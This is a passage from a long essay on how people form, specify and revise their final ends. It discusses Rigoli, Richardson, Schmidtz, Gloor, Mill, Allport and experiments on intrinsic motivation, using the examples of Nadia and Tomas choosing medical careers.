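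Rigoli gives the three probabilities as 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. His tables can produce these figures only if Alexander found conquest more attractive than philosophy before he considered any rewards. The difference matters because Rigoli uses the spread of the probabilities to predict how vigorously someone will pursue their ultimate value. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 are nearly as even as possible, so they would predict that Alexander pursued conquest half-heartedly. Part of his drive therefore has to come from the starting probabilities, and Rigoli leaves the details of how people learn those to later research.

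In a second calculation, which concerns mood, the brain estimates how likely reward is given the value it has selected. For conquest, this probability is 0.73. Mood therefore need not match vigour. Rigoli describes believers who think that the purpose of life is to suffer for their sins. They may pursue this purpose with great energy, because every alternative seems worse, and still be miserable.

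Rigoli also allows for temptation. Suppose Alexander expects to spend half his life at the palace and a quarter in each of the other places. Conquest still scores higher than luxury, 0.65 to 0.43. But something he strongly associates with the palace, such as the smell of wine, makes the palace rewards count for more, and luxury then scores higher, 0.54 to 0.49. When the smell fades, conquest is ahead again. An observer who saw only the drinking might think his values had changed.

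According to Rigoli, the brain settles on one rule and applies it even where it works badly, because working out the best action afresh in every situation is too difficult and a rule that usually works saves most of the effort. Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation of why planners store intermediate goals. But for Yudkowsky the stored goal has no value of its own, whereas Rigoli thinks that people come to pursue it as an end in itself. This agrees with the view that means turn into ends. Rigoli also thinks that the whole calculation is unconscious. If he is right, Nadia may have chosen medicine because it brought admiration and relieved her distress at other people's pain, and she could not discover this by asking herself why she chose it.

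Rigoli proposes the theory and illustrates it with invented numbers, but reports no experiment. He acknowledges that it reduces all inbuilt experiences to reward or punishment, that it leaves out planning, and that people may act on several ultimate values at once.

### Do higher goals steer behaviour?

If higher goals control lower ones, people who do the same thing for different reasons should do it differently. Segar, Eccles and Richardson (2011), in *Rebranding exercise*, looked for such differences among women aged 40 to 60 in clerical jobs at a university in the American Midwest. Of 400 women sampled at random, 275 took part. Each wrote down her most important goal for exercising and why it mattered to her. The researchers sorted the answers into groups, the largest of which were healthy ageing (36 per cent), quality of life, such as sleeping better or feeling centred (22 per cent),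 and current health (20 per cent). The women reported how much they exercised at the start of the study, a month later and a year later.

In the main analysis of 226 women, those who exercised for quality of life did 25 per cent more than those who exercised for current health and 34 per cent more than those who exercised for weight or appearance. They also did 15 per cent more than the healthy-ageing group, though that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.06). Yet the quality-of-life group and the two health groups rated their higher goals as equally valuable. Segar and colleagues suggest that a woman who exercises to feel better can tell the same day whether it has worked, while one who wants to avoid illness in old age gets no such feedback. In Nadia's sum, the weights would be the same, but some women would have much better evidence that exercise was working.

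A simpler explanation is that the exercise came first. The researchers asked for reasons only once, at the start, and the women's exercise habits changed little over the year. Women who already exercised a lot may have noticed that they slept better and given that as their reason. The instructions may also have influenced the answers. They included an example of a woman whose higher goal was to live a long and healthy life, and healthy ageing was the most common reply.

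An experiment can deal with the first of these problems by randomly choosing who thinks about their reasons. Höchli, Brügger and colleagues (*Using a Goal Theoretical Perspective to Reduce Negative and Promote Positive Spillover*, 2019) did this with 1,269 people in a Swiss campaign that asked them to cycle to work on at least half their working days for up to two months. One group had only the campaign's goal. A second also wrote down why they wanted to cycle, then why that mattered, and finished the sentence "I want to be a person who…". A third group wrote down practical steps, and a fourth did both exercises.

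Thinking about the "why" did not help people keep cycling after the campaign. Across all groups, people cycled 0.88 days a week more at the end of the campaign than before it, but three months later the gain had almost disappeared, and it faded just as fast in the "why" group as in the others. The researchers had expected the "why" to matter most in this period, because people can relax once they meet a target, while the higher goal of being a healthy person is never finished. Thinking about reasons also didn't lead people to exercise more or eat better.

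The only effect appeared at the end of the campaign, when the "why" group cycled 0.21 days a week more than the group with only the campaign's goal, or about one extra day every five weeks. Even this evidence is weak, because it comes from one of three comparisons and the paper reports a p-value of 0.020, while its test statistic of 2.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The group that wrote down both reasons and steps, which should have done best, showed no reliable gain. In *Making New Year's Resolutions that Stick*, people who focused on both a higher and a lower goal put in more effort than those who focused on a higher goal alone, but no other groups differed.

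Höchli and colleagues offer several explanations for the disappointing result. The participants were volunteers who already cycled about three days a week, so they had limited room to improve. People in the other groups may also have thought of their own reasons without prompting, since a goal can bring to mind the higher goal it serves. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test this way, because although a difference between the groups would support it, finding no difference would hardly count against it.

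A more basic doubt is whether people's reasons come before their behaviour at all. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which the cycling researchers discuss, people infer their attitudes partly by observing what they do. Tomas might do push-ups because his flatmate does, then, when asked why, conclude that he must care about his health. Random assignment partly answers this objection, because a difference between the groups at the end can't be due to how much they cycled beforehand. But the researchers assigned people to write down a reason, and a reason someone makes up on the spot could still influence them afterwards. So even a large effect would not have shown that these reasons had guided anyone before the experiment.

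Better evidence comes from experiments that change what people believe a task achieves. In one experiment, described in a review by Höchli and colleagues, fundraising callers read stories about how their work helped others. For up to a month afterwards, they raised more money than callers who had not read the stories. The callers presumably already cared about other people, and they learned that their job served that end. We would expect this result if people put effort into a task because they believe it serves an end they already have, though the stories could also have made the callers care more about others.

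Higher goals might also influence which means people choose, even if they don't make people try harder. In *What matters to cardiac patients?*, IJzerman, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026) asked 629 Dutch people with heart or vascular disease to set a health goal. About half, chosen at random, first set a life goal, such as seeing their grandchildren grow up. Those who set a life goal had no stronger intentions to change their lifestyle, but 17.3 per cent of them chose to work on stress, compared with 9.3 per cent of the others. About two thirds of each group chose exercise. The researchers measured choices and intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the patients went on to address their stress.

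All these studies depend on what people report when asked, a difficulty they share with interviews and surveys about values. Powers's test for the controlled variable avoids this difficulty. The observer guesses what a person is trying to keep constant, disturbs it and watches whether they act to restore it. Suppose Tomas hurts his wrist and can't do push-ups. If he takes up running, his goal was probably fitness. If he starts sleeping more and cooking proper meals, it was more likely health in general. If he goes to the pub with the flatmate he used to train with, he may have been doing the push-ups for the company.

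## The view that ends are settled by reasoning, not only served by it

Powers's test works only if a person is already trying to keep something definite constant. Nadia's sum also required a definite idea of what counts as relieving suffering. When she gave public health a 0.8 chance of relieving as much suffering as she hoped to, she was counting people who would never fall ill because someone had vaccinated them. Suppose she had counted only people who were already ill. Medicine would keep its 0.5, but public health might drop to 0.2. Its total would then be 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.5 instead of 7.5, well below medicine's 7.0, even though her weights and her beliefs about what each career leads to would be the same.

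She can't use statistics to decide which way to count. Several philosophers conclude that many goals are more definite versions of a vague end, rather than means to a fixed value or separate ends, and that people have to work out these versions by reasoning.

### Goals too vague to act on

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport spent around half a billion francs on a transport system called Aramis. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changes or stops. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, imagines a commuter who hears this description and says we should build it. He thinks the right answer is "build what?" Nobody had finished deciding what they wanted, so they could not ask a supplier to bid for a part.

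Personal aims are often just as vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a successful career and loyalty to one's friends, which people often want before they have a clear idea of what either involves. Until they make such an end more definite, they can't look for means to it, rank outcomes by it, or tell which outcomes would be good enough to settle for.

Aristotle says that we deliberate about what leads to our ends and not about the ends themselves. This still leaves room for reasoning about what an end consists of because, as Wiggins (1980) points out in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, things "toward the end" include its constituents, which are what realizer desires are for, as well as its causes. A doctor, in Aristotle's example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. But if her patient is an eighty-year-old whose hip is failing, she has to ask whether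 health means walking without pain or avoiding a dangerous operation.

Wiggins reads Aristotle as treating this as an intellectual problem that takes practical wisdom to solve. Someone who wants a satisfying profession has to work out what would count as one before looking for the means to it. Wiggins also attributes to Aristotle the view that we wish for things because we think them good, rather than the other way round. Hume held nearly the opposite view, that our ends come from feeling. If Aristotle is right, Nadia could come to want something different just by thinking harder about what is good.

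According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai went further and held in 1962 that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. A choice between two drugs makes this more plausible. If one drug works better and has no drawbacks, the doctor only has to look that up. If it works better but makes the patient sick for a month, somebody has to decide how much a month of comfort matters. The choice of means is then difficult only because it involves a second end, the patient's comfort.

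A Humean can accept the example and still resist the conclusion. If the patient already cares about comfort to some fixed degree, the doctor's task is still a calculation, though a longer one. Kolnai's claim also depends on the premise that people often haven't settled how much they care about each end until they deliberate, which is a psychological claim that the example doesn't establish.

### Richardson's definition

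The fullest account of how people make an end definite comes from Henry Richardson's book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, defines specification as a relation between two ends, or between two norms (rules about what to do). His conditions, which he first worked out for moral norms, are roughly these:

- The new end is of the same type as the old one, so that an aim doesn't turn into a mere permission, for example.
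- Anything that would fulfil the new end would also fulfil the old one.
- The new end adds something of substance, such as what to do, when, how, or for whom.
- Nothing it adds is irrelevant to the old end.

"Helping people by preventing illness" meets all four conditions as a specification of "helping people". "Getting rich" fails the second condition, because Nadia could get rich without helping anyone. "Helping people while wearing a green hat" fails the fourth.

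Specification differs from deduction, which applies a rule that is already definite. If Nadia's rule were to help every person on every occasion in every way she could, she could deduce that she must help anyone she met who needed it. The rule would also require her to be on the ward and in the vaccination office at the same time, so she would have to give it up or break it. Richardson says the ends and norms we begin with are not absolute in this sense. "Help people" was never a claim about every possible act, so Nadia can narrow it without contradicting what she used to think.

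It also differs from means-end reasoning, because the link between the two ends is not causal. Preventing a child's measles is itself a way of helping the child, not a cause of Nadia's helping the child later. She can therefore decide, without learning any new fact about consequences, that helping people means preventing illness. She might have known the vaccination figures for years and found them impressive but irrelevant to her. After the decision, the same figures bear directly on what she should do, and "become a doctor" is no longer the obvious conclusion.

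Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, doubts that specifying an end amounts to deliberating about ends. He says a person can wonder whether to run two miles without wondering whether to get some exercise, and can choose a maroon tie without asking whether to wear a suit. This is right about running, because the runner already knows what counts as exercise and is only picking an instance of it. Nadia doesn't yet know what counts as helping, and her decision changes the standard by which she will judge all her later choices. But Schmidtz is right that she has not asked whether to help people at all, and making that end more definite does not show that it was worth having.

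### Is any specification better than another?

Looking after the sick, preventing illness and giving money to whoever asks for it all meet Richardson's conditions for a specification of "helping people", so his definition leaves open which of them Nadia should adopt. Richardson himself raises the Humean challenge that although people may deliberate about their ends, this doesn't show that changing an end by deliberation can be rational. Nadia might drift towards whichever version appeals to her at the time and call the result reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that there are no straightforward criteria for success here, and that it is often unclear when someone has finished.

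In his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he answers that a person should specify an end in the way that makes all their ends fit together best. Learning to perceive situations well helps them notice which of their ends are at stake. Suppose Nadia thinks again of the child who died of measles on her ward. She is certain that anyone who had vaccinated the child would have helped her, even though the child was well at the time. An account of helping that covers only people who are already ill doesn't fit that judgement, so she has a reason to reject it.

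A general end can be tested against a single case, though this may seem odd. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, Garver reports that Richardson thinks the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was wrong to assume that the most authoritative judgements must also be the most general. Often "the most concrete propositions are among the firmest." Nadia, for example, is surer about the child than about any theory of what helping is.

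She may also remember sitting up with a dying man for whom nobody could do anything more. If she is just as certain that this helped him, then helping can't consist only in prevention. The best fit might include both. She would then have learned something about her end but would still have to choose a career, and that choice would have to depend more on her other ends. Seeking the best fit rules out some specifications but may leave more than one.

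Critics can object that if several versions fit equally well, Nadia's choice among them is arbitrary, as the Humean said. They can add that a good fit is too easy to achieve. An exhausted student could redefine helping people as whatever leaves her evenings free, and her ends would then fit together better than before. To explain what is wrong with that, Richardson has to give weight to her firm judgements about particular cases and not let her discard them whenever they are inconvenient. This correction would not work for someone who has already lost those judgements.

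Some philosophers also question why fit should matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Niko Kolodny has argued that we may have no reason to make our attitudes coherent. Others regard coherence as a side effect of responding correctly to reasons. If they are right, the fact that prevention fits Nadia's other ends is at most a sign that she has decided well, and whatever makes prevention worth caring about would justify her decision. Humeans cannot easily use this objection, since they rely on an undefended norm of their own.

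The two sides may also be closer than they sound. Many Humeans allow that people can criticise a desire for its effect on their other desires. Richardson accepts a general form of internalism, the view that a person's reasons must connect with something that already motivates that person. Both would let Nadia revise her idea of helping in light of other things she cares about. They disagree about whether she is then finding out what would satisfy desires she already had, or settling something that her desires had left open.

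Richardson's later work on morality leans towards the second answer. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) describes his account, in which two people may start with a right that is real but indeterminate and work out between them how to respect it. If others accept their solution and the moral community eventually ratifies it, the norm becomes determinate. This account concerns rights and duties between people, and Nadia has no community to ratify her career. But it shows how reasoning could help make an answer correct rather than discover one that already existed.

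Nobody should expect a procedure that settles every case. In medical ethics, many writers adopted specification because principles such as doing good and respecting autonomy are too abstract to apply directly, and because weighing them against each other seemed too loose. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends the view that nobody can spell out such principles completely, because no formula fully captures how moral properties depend on other facts. Richardson can accept this, because he denies that practical reasoning has a logic of its own and thinks the deliberator, not some ultimate principle, decides when to stop.

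Garver finds Richardson's arguments convincing but points out that people may not welcome having their ends always open to revision. He suggests that Sidgwick and John Stuart Mill wanted to protect individuals from having to defend their way of life in public, and so denied that people can reason about ends. Nadia's father could also use Richardson's method, and might keep asking her whether her idea of helping people fits the rest of her life.

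### Choosing an end for a reason

Specification starts from an end a person already has. Schmidtz asks how someone could have a reason to adopt an end that they then value for itself. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what she wants to do with her life, but she wants to do something, and her lack of direction bothers her. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

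Her teenage wish to settle on a career is what Schmidtz calls a *maieutic end*, an end that a person achieves by acquiring other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery, a common comparison for how Socrates drew ideas out of his students.

Schmidtz argues that Kate can want surgery for itself even if she chose it in order to have a career. Surgery may then seem to be a means to a career rather than something she wants for itself, but he replies that this confuses her reasons for choosing the end with her reasons for pursuing it. He might have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a job at a research university, but he could still want to write after he retires.

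The two kinds of reason can be separated because a person who achieves a maieutic end no longer has it to pursue. If Kate had gone into surgery for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to be a surgeon. But when she settles on surgery, her wish to settle on a career is satisfied, and her commitment to surgery no longer depends on it. She may still value having a career, just as Schmidtz values his parked car, though he has nothing to do about the car unless the brake fails and it starts to roll downhill.

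On this view, a chain of "why?" questions can stop at an end that was itself chosen for a reason. Kate studies anatomy to become a surgeon. Asked why she wants to be a surgeon, she may have no further answer, like Hume's man when asked why he hates pain. Hume took that as a sign that reason had nothing more to contribute. But Kate can still say why she *took up* surgery. She wanted a career, and she wanted a career because she wanted something to live for.

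Schmidtz tries to find a reason even for the wish for something to live for, which seems to be an end that nobody chose. People begin with an instinct to survive, he says, and having something to live for strengthens their will to survive, so the instinct gives them a reason to look for it. Once they have found it, survival becomes a means of pursuing it. The chain of ends then forms a circle, the possibility Vranas noticed in Aristotle's argument. Schmidtz thinks the circle is harmless because each link depends on facts about human psychology. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs only at the start, rather than to the foundations of a building.

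The circle gives Kate a reason for every choice in it. But it may not give her a reason to choose surgery in particular, since a gambler or a man pursuing a vendetta could complete the same circle. Schmidtz offers some ways to compare ends. A good end should feel important, suit the person's talents, and be demanding without being overwhelming. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find it intolerable, so it can't give her the sense of competence that surgery does. A chess grandmaster may be perfectly satisfied with his life even though chess has withered his ability to care about anything else. Schmidtz thinks we can still question his choice if he could have had more to live for.

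These are sensible tests, but they measure what an end does for the person who has it. The gambler might fail them, while the man with the vendetta might pass. Schmidtz claims only that final ends "can be rational as choices, not as ends per se", and says his model uses only ordinary means-end reasoning. Fehige could accept nearly all of it, because his instrumentalism already lets people change their desires when the change would leave them better satisfied. Schmidtz's argument does defeat the cruder view that nobody can have had a reason to adopt an end they now value for itself.

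It also makes goals harder to predict. Schmidtz says that if none of Kate's options stands out, she may do best to pick one and hope to grow into it, much as someone who needs a car must eventually buy one even if no model is clearly the best. So two students could start with the same basic values and beliefs, pick differently, and have different ends ten years later. An observer who knew everything about them at sixteen could not have predicted either career. Schmidtz says that whether people do grow into their choices this way is an empirical question.

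If Nadia's story was like Kate's, she may have left medicine because by her third year it no longer gave her something to live for. On Schmidtz's account, settling on a career would then have become a goal for her again. Her final end would have changed, but the purpose that led her to public health would be the same one that first led her to medicine.

### Life goals and life plans

Kate could be more or less serious about surgery. Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics, reserves the term *life goal* for something a person wants for its own sake and has successfully adopted an "optimizing mindset" towards. Such a person tries to keep the goal from changing, cares about it everywhere and not only in some role or during working hours, and looks for better ways to achieve it.

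A *life plan* lacks this mindset and usually serves the person's needs. An academic career, for instance, may satisfy someone's curiosity and need for status. Gloor also counts a doctor's work as a life plan if the doctor works hard and cares a great deal about saving lives in the hospital, but never considers whether a different career would save more or whether to give money to fight poverty abroad.

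Before an objective can become a life goal, a person has to understand, at least intuitively, what it means to be strategic about an objective. They also have to decide that the objective is worth orienting their life around, so that they no longer see it as a way of meeting their needs. This needn't feel like a decision, and some people find that they can't imagine choosing otherwise. Gloor includes the word "successfully" in his definition because people deceive themselves. Someone might work hard to keep believing that they care about the poor while mainly pursuing approval.

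Changing a life plan can be a sensible step in a person's development. If Nadia went into medicine for security and respect, and public health offers more of both, switching sacrifices nothing she cared about. Replacing a life goal is different, because part of having a life goal is trying to keep it from being replaced. Suppose someone has made ending malaria their life goal and foresees that in ten years they will care only about opera. They may expect to be perfectly happy, but by their present goal the change is a failure, because one fewer person will be working to end malaria. Gloor thinks people who have gone through such a change often say their past self feels like someone else.

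He admits that the line between life goals and life plans is not sharp. Both grow out of the same needs and rely on the same psychology, and even very committed people can abandon their life goals if circumstances are bad enough. His account also rests on introspection, not experiments. But it adds something to Schmidtz's account, in which Kate's wish to settle on a career goes away once she has one. A person's need for sleep, company and respect continues after they adopt a life goal and can conflict with it for decades.

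Gloor leaves room for Tomas, who stayed where he was, even though the optimising mindset may seem to favour Nadia, who asked where she could do most good. Some life goals consist in living up to a role or an ideal, such as being a good parent, and can't be reduced to a score. Achilles leapt into battles without calculating whether he would survive to become famous. That makes little sense if he was trying to maximise his fame, but it is how the bravest warrior would behave. Tomas may want above all to be a good doctor to the patients he has. Gloor says he is not entirely satisfied with this category, and it does blur his definition, since it is hard to say what optimising would mean for Tomas.

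A person can also have a life goal without knowing exactly what it is. They might resolve to pursue whatever goal they would choose after long and careful thought about their values. If they later change their mind in the way they intended, the original goal has not failed. But Gloor expects such thought to leave much undecided. He argues that some interpretations of "doing good impartially" are wrong but more than one is defensible, so two people who reflect equally well could reach different conclusions.

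His description of how people choose makes that likely. When deciding whether to spend a weekend skiing or at home, he finds himself redescribing the options until one feels right. If he chooses skiing, staying home has gone from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring". He thinks people choose careers and life goals in much the same way, and that this freedom to redescribe helps them resist temptation but also helps them rationalise. This is a problem for Richardson's appeal to fit, because Nadia could redescribe her other ends until prevention fitted them. It is just as much a problem for Fehige's advice to picture each option vividly and see which one pleases, since the pleasure may depend on the description she starts with.

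### Between a new means and a new end

Garver describes someone who sets out to become a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more they see of medicine. This person has replaced one end with another that they now think is better. The switch counts as a change of ends under Richardson's second condition, because practising law is not a way of practising medicine.

The same condition gives a less clear result for Nadia. Preventing illness is a more definite version of helping people, but not of treating the sick, because a vaccination programme treats people who are well. So she has specified her end if at sixteen she wanted to help people, but replaced it if she wanted to treat the sick. She may not have distinguished the two at that age, because treating the sick was the only way of helping people she had pictured, and nothing had made her ask whether it was all she wanted or just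 one example. If so, there may be no fact about which end she had. She has since answered a question that her earlier goal left open, and her answer is neither a new means to the old end nor clearly a new end.

Gloor's test has the same problem. Replacing a life goal is a failure by the standard of the old one, but a vague goal doesn't provide a definite standard. Nadia's move is a loss by the standard of "treat the sick", but it could be the first serious attempt to carry out the goal "help people".

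Her argument with Tomas is also hard to classify in Stevenson's terms. They may agree on all the figures and both want to help people, yet disagree about what helping is. More data wouldn't settle this, but they can do more than state their preferences. Nadia can remind Tomas of the child with measles, and he can remind her of the dying man. Either might be moved by the other's case, because it appeals to something they already accept. They might also both accept the two cases and still disagree about which matters more.

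One could try to find out what Nadia's earlier goal covered by asking how she would have responded to the measles case at sixteen. Her old goal already included the new one if she would have readily counted vaccinating the child as helping, but not if she would have said that this wasn't what she meant. Her memory is poor evidence now, since someone who has just changed course has good reason to remember having wanted it all along. The personal statement she wrote for medical school would be better evidence, unless she wrote it to please the admissions committee.

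## The view that means turn into ends

Nadia's personal statement might show only what she wanted at sixteen. Suppose Tomas wrote in his, much as she did, that he would become a doctor because doctors make sick people better. In his third year he took the same epidemiology course as Nadia, and he accepts that he could prevent more illness outside medicine than he will ever cure inside it. Yet those figures don't even tempt him to leave, though they should if medicine were still only a shortcut for him.

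Tomas may have come to want medicine for itself. If so, his ends have changed but his stated goal hasn't, and nobody has noticed because he kept doing what he had always said he would do. This change could have happened without a decision like that of Kate, the teenager in Schmidtz's example, who chose to make surgery her end.

### Mill on money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill uses money as an example. He says money is at first no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet people often want to have money more than they want to spend it, and this wish can keep growing even as they lose interest in what it could buy. Mill explains this by association, since money helps us get so many of the things we want that we come to want it for its own sake.

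Mill thinks people have no original desire for virtue either. They learn that it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and some come to love it even when it does neither. He welcomes this because someone who loves virtue for itself is a blessing to other people, whereas lovers of money, power and fame often do harm.

Mill also believed that happiness is the only thing anyone desires as an end, which seems to rule out a miser who wants money for itself. His answer is that money has become *part* of the miser's happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accuses him of a glaring contradiction. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin is neither. Mill could reply that the miser wants the pleasure of owning the coin, and he says something similar about virtue. But then the coin is still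 a means to pleasure and hasn't become an end.

Moore's objection doesn't refute Mill's observation about misers, but it does show a danger in describing every end as a part of happiness. On that description, Tomas wanted happiness at sixteen and still wants it now, so his ends can't have changed, however much his feelings about medicine do.

### Allport's sailor

The psychologist Gordon Allport turned the idea into a general theory of adult motives. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued against colleagues who traced everything adults want to a few instincts. William McDougall, for example, thought that a mother, a philanthropist and a collector of bric-a-brac all drew on the parental instinct. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but wrote that any bond that remains is "historical, not functional." In his view, adult motives no longer depend on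 the earlier ones, just as a full-grown tree no longer depends on its seed.

One of Allport's examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wage, but he still longs for the sea, perhaps more than ever. A musician who practised hard because someone had insulted his playing now loves his instrument more than anything. A young mother looks after a child she didn't want because she fears the law and the neighbours. She comes to love him, and sticks by him even when he grows up to be a criminal who costs her money and makes the neighbours disapprove of her. Allport also mentions students who take a subject to please their parents and end up absorbed in it for life, and something similar may have happened to Tomas.

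Allport supported these stories with experiments, many of them on animals. In one, a researcher coated rats' ears twice, four days apart, with collodion, a liquid that dries into a film. The rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them a great deal. He also cited a mollusc that burrows in time with the tides and keeps the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory.

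These experiments show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that the rat wants to clean its ears, and the mollusc probably doesn't want anything. Allport's human evidence has a similar problem because it includes stammers and phobias, and a man with a lifelong terror of locomotives does not value being terrified. "Functional autonomy" therefore covers habits and compulsions as well as means that have become ends.

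The sailor and the mother are better examples, but Allport has to guess at their original motives. The sailor may always have loved being far from home, and only discovered this when he went to sea for work. Then the sea would be an instance of something he already wanted, and his longing for it would not be a new end. Allport also chose people whose attachment had lasted. To know how often means turn into ends, we would also have to count the sailors who left the sea and didn't miss it.

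### Why doesn't everyone love getting dressed?

In an earlier version of the theory, Robert Woodworth held that "mechanisms", or ways of getting something, could become "drives". McDougall objected in 1920 that, if so, habits should become more compelling the better we master them. Adults have practised walking and dressing thousands of times, yet they generally walk to get somewhere and dress to go out.

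Allport accepted this objection and changed the theory to meet it. He argued that a skill is motivating in itself only while someone is still mastering it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive, but both lose this eagerness once the skill becomes automatic. People never perfect art, science or love, so these can hold their interest for life. On this account, Tomas would stop enjoying taking blood once he could do it without thinking, but would stay interested in diagnosis because there is always a harder case.

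This answer fits ambitious craftsmen better than Allport's other examples. A city-dweller who yearns for his native hills isn't trying to perfect anything. Allport also admits in a footnote that some people seem to enjoy walking or talking for its own sake, long after they have learned how.

Allport expected a different objection from behaviourists, who could say that old surroundings trigger old behaviour. An angler who has always fished on warm June days might feel like fishing whenever the weather in the city turns warm. Allport replied that this explanation makes people's interests depend on chance. It doesn't explain why they seek out what interests them, overcome obstacles to get it and suppress impulses that interfere. His reply is fair for the sailor if he spends his holidays finding a boat, but less so if he only feels wistful when he smells salt water.

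### How reward could create a desire

Allport describes motives that no longer depend on their origins, but says less about how they become independent. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder offers a mechanism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an infant who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. If the infant notices that its mother helps with both, it will want her nearby as a means. But Schroeder thinks it can also come to want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it has noticed the connection. Because her presence so often comes just before the things the infant wants, *reward-based learning*, an unconscious process that strengthens whatever tends to lead to reward, produces a new intrinsic desire for it.

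Tomas could have acquired a desire for medicine in the same way. On the wards, patients thanked him, teachers praised him and he saw people recover, all of which he already wanted. A desire formed this way wouldn't depend on the belief that doctors do the most good, so he could keep it even after learning from epidemiology that the belief was wrong.

Schroeder's wider theory is harder to accept. He holds that to desire something is to use the thought of it to drive this kind of learning. Critics object that a creature could then desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding their absence or being inclined to bring them about. But someone can reject this definition and still agree that many desires begin through reward.

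If reward creates a desire, losing the reward might destroy the desire. Allport notes that a dog trained to salivate at a bell will stop if food no longer follows. Tomas might likewise lose his love of medicine after two years of ungrateful patients and bad supervisors. Allport replies that a single accident or bereavement can leave someone with a lifelong phobia, even if nothing like it ever happens again. But phobias may be a special case, because people who avoid what they fear never learn that it is harmless, so we can't assume that a love of medicine would last as long without reward.

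### When an activity fuses with its goal

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that an activity comes to seem like its own end when people stop separating it in their minds from the goal it serves. They call this *means-ends fusion* and treat it as a matter of degree. They list four things that bring it about:

- repeatedly pairing the activity with the goal
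- a unique connection between the two, so that the activity serves only that goal and nothing else serves it as well
- a similarity between the activity and the goal
- reaching the goal soon after the activity, or during it

Fishbach and Woolley's *The structure of intrinsic motivation* uses a stroll in the park as a typical example of an activity done for its own sake. People asked why they are taking a stroll can only say that they wanted one. The same walk is a means when it is part of a commute, and the walker then watches the time and tries not to arrive sweaty. Fishbach and Woolley argue that almost any goal can motivate us intrinsically, whereas an older approach holds that certain goals, such as competence and autonomy, are more likely than others to do so. Gamblers, for example, pursue money, which people often regard as the least intrinsic of goals, but they connect the prospect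 of winning so closely with pulling the lever that they want to pull it again.

Fusion can also weaken. In a 1973 experiment, researchers offered a "Good Player Award" to children who liked drawing. The children drew for the award, but were much less likely to draw later, when they didn't expect another one. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that the award weakened the connection between drawing and expressing oneself. If that is right, ends can also turn into means. A student who loved biology might enjoy it less after a few years of treating it as a way to get into medical school.

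### Testing fusion with five yuan

In *It's about time* (2018), Woolley and Fishbach predicted that people would find a task more interesting if its reward arrived sooner, because they would connect the two more closely. Their experiments supported this, but the participants might have mistaken their pleasure about the money for interest in the task. In *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* (2022), Liu, Yang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation.

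They first repeated the basic experiment with 87 students at a Chinese university, who read extracts from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. On top of a basic payment for everyone, the researchers promised one group an extra 5 yuan (less than a dollar) straight afterwards and a second group the same amount three days later. They offered a third group nothing extra. The students answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 7, mostly about how much they had enjoyed the reading. The average was 5.15 with an immediate bonus, 4.41 with a delayed one and 3.77 with none.

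A second experiment comes closer to testing what happens when the purpose has gone. Another 58 students did one reading task and came back three days later for a second. By then, half had received their bonus and knew they would get nothing more, while the other half were about to be paid. Those who had already received the bonus rated the second reading at 5.18, compared with 4.41 for those still waiting. If the students were only mistaking pleasure at the money for interest, those about to be paid should have given the higher rating.

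In an experiment with 144 students, the researchers also varied the size of the bonus. Students who expected an immediate bonus gave an average rating of 6.10, compared with 5.33 for those who had to wait. Raising the bonus from 5 to 7 yuan made a smaller difference (5.91 against 5.52), which could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.067). So the effect of an early bonus doesn't seem to come simply from money being worth more when it arrives sooner.

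The results are consistent but not very strong. The difference in the second experiment was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and without a group that got no bonus, we can't tell whether the early bonus raised interest or the wait lowered it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an easy 5 yuan may have put people in a good mood, which then affected how they saw the reading. Three days is also much shorter than a career, so the results may not apply to long-term work.

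More basically, fusing a means with an end is not the same as having a new end. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (2025), a study of New Year's resolutions, describes intrinsic motivation as pursuing a goal whose benefits people can't separate, in their minds or in time, from the pursuit. But someone may fail to separate two things and still want only one of them. If a gambler stopped pulling the lever as soon as he learned that the machine never paid out, he was pulling it for the chance of winning. Enjoying an activity shows that it is rewarding now, but we would need to take the reward away to find out whether the person wanted the activity without it.

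### Ngo's argument from genes

Some people go further and suggest that if strategies keep turning into things we care about, perhaps we should stop dividing goals into ends and means. The researcher Richard Ngo argues for this with an analogy. If you sorted a plant's genes into "instrumental" genes, which help the plant reproduce, and "terminal" genes, which the plant passes on for their own sake, you might put the genes for chlorophyll in the terminal group because they hardly ever change. You could then correctly predict that other genes would gradually change in whatever ways best helped to pass on the chlorophyll genes.

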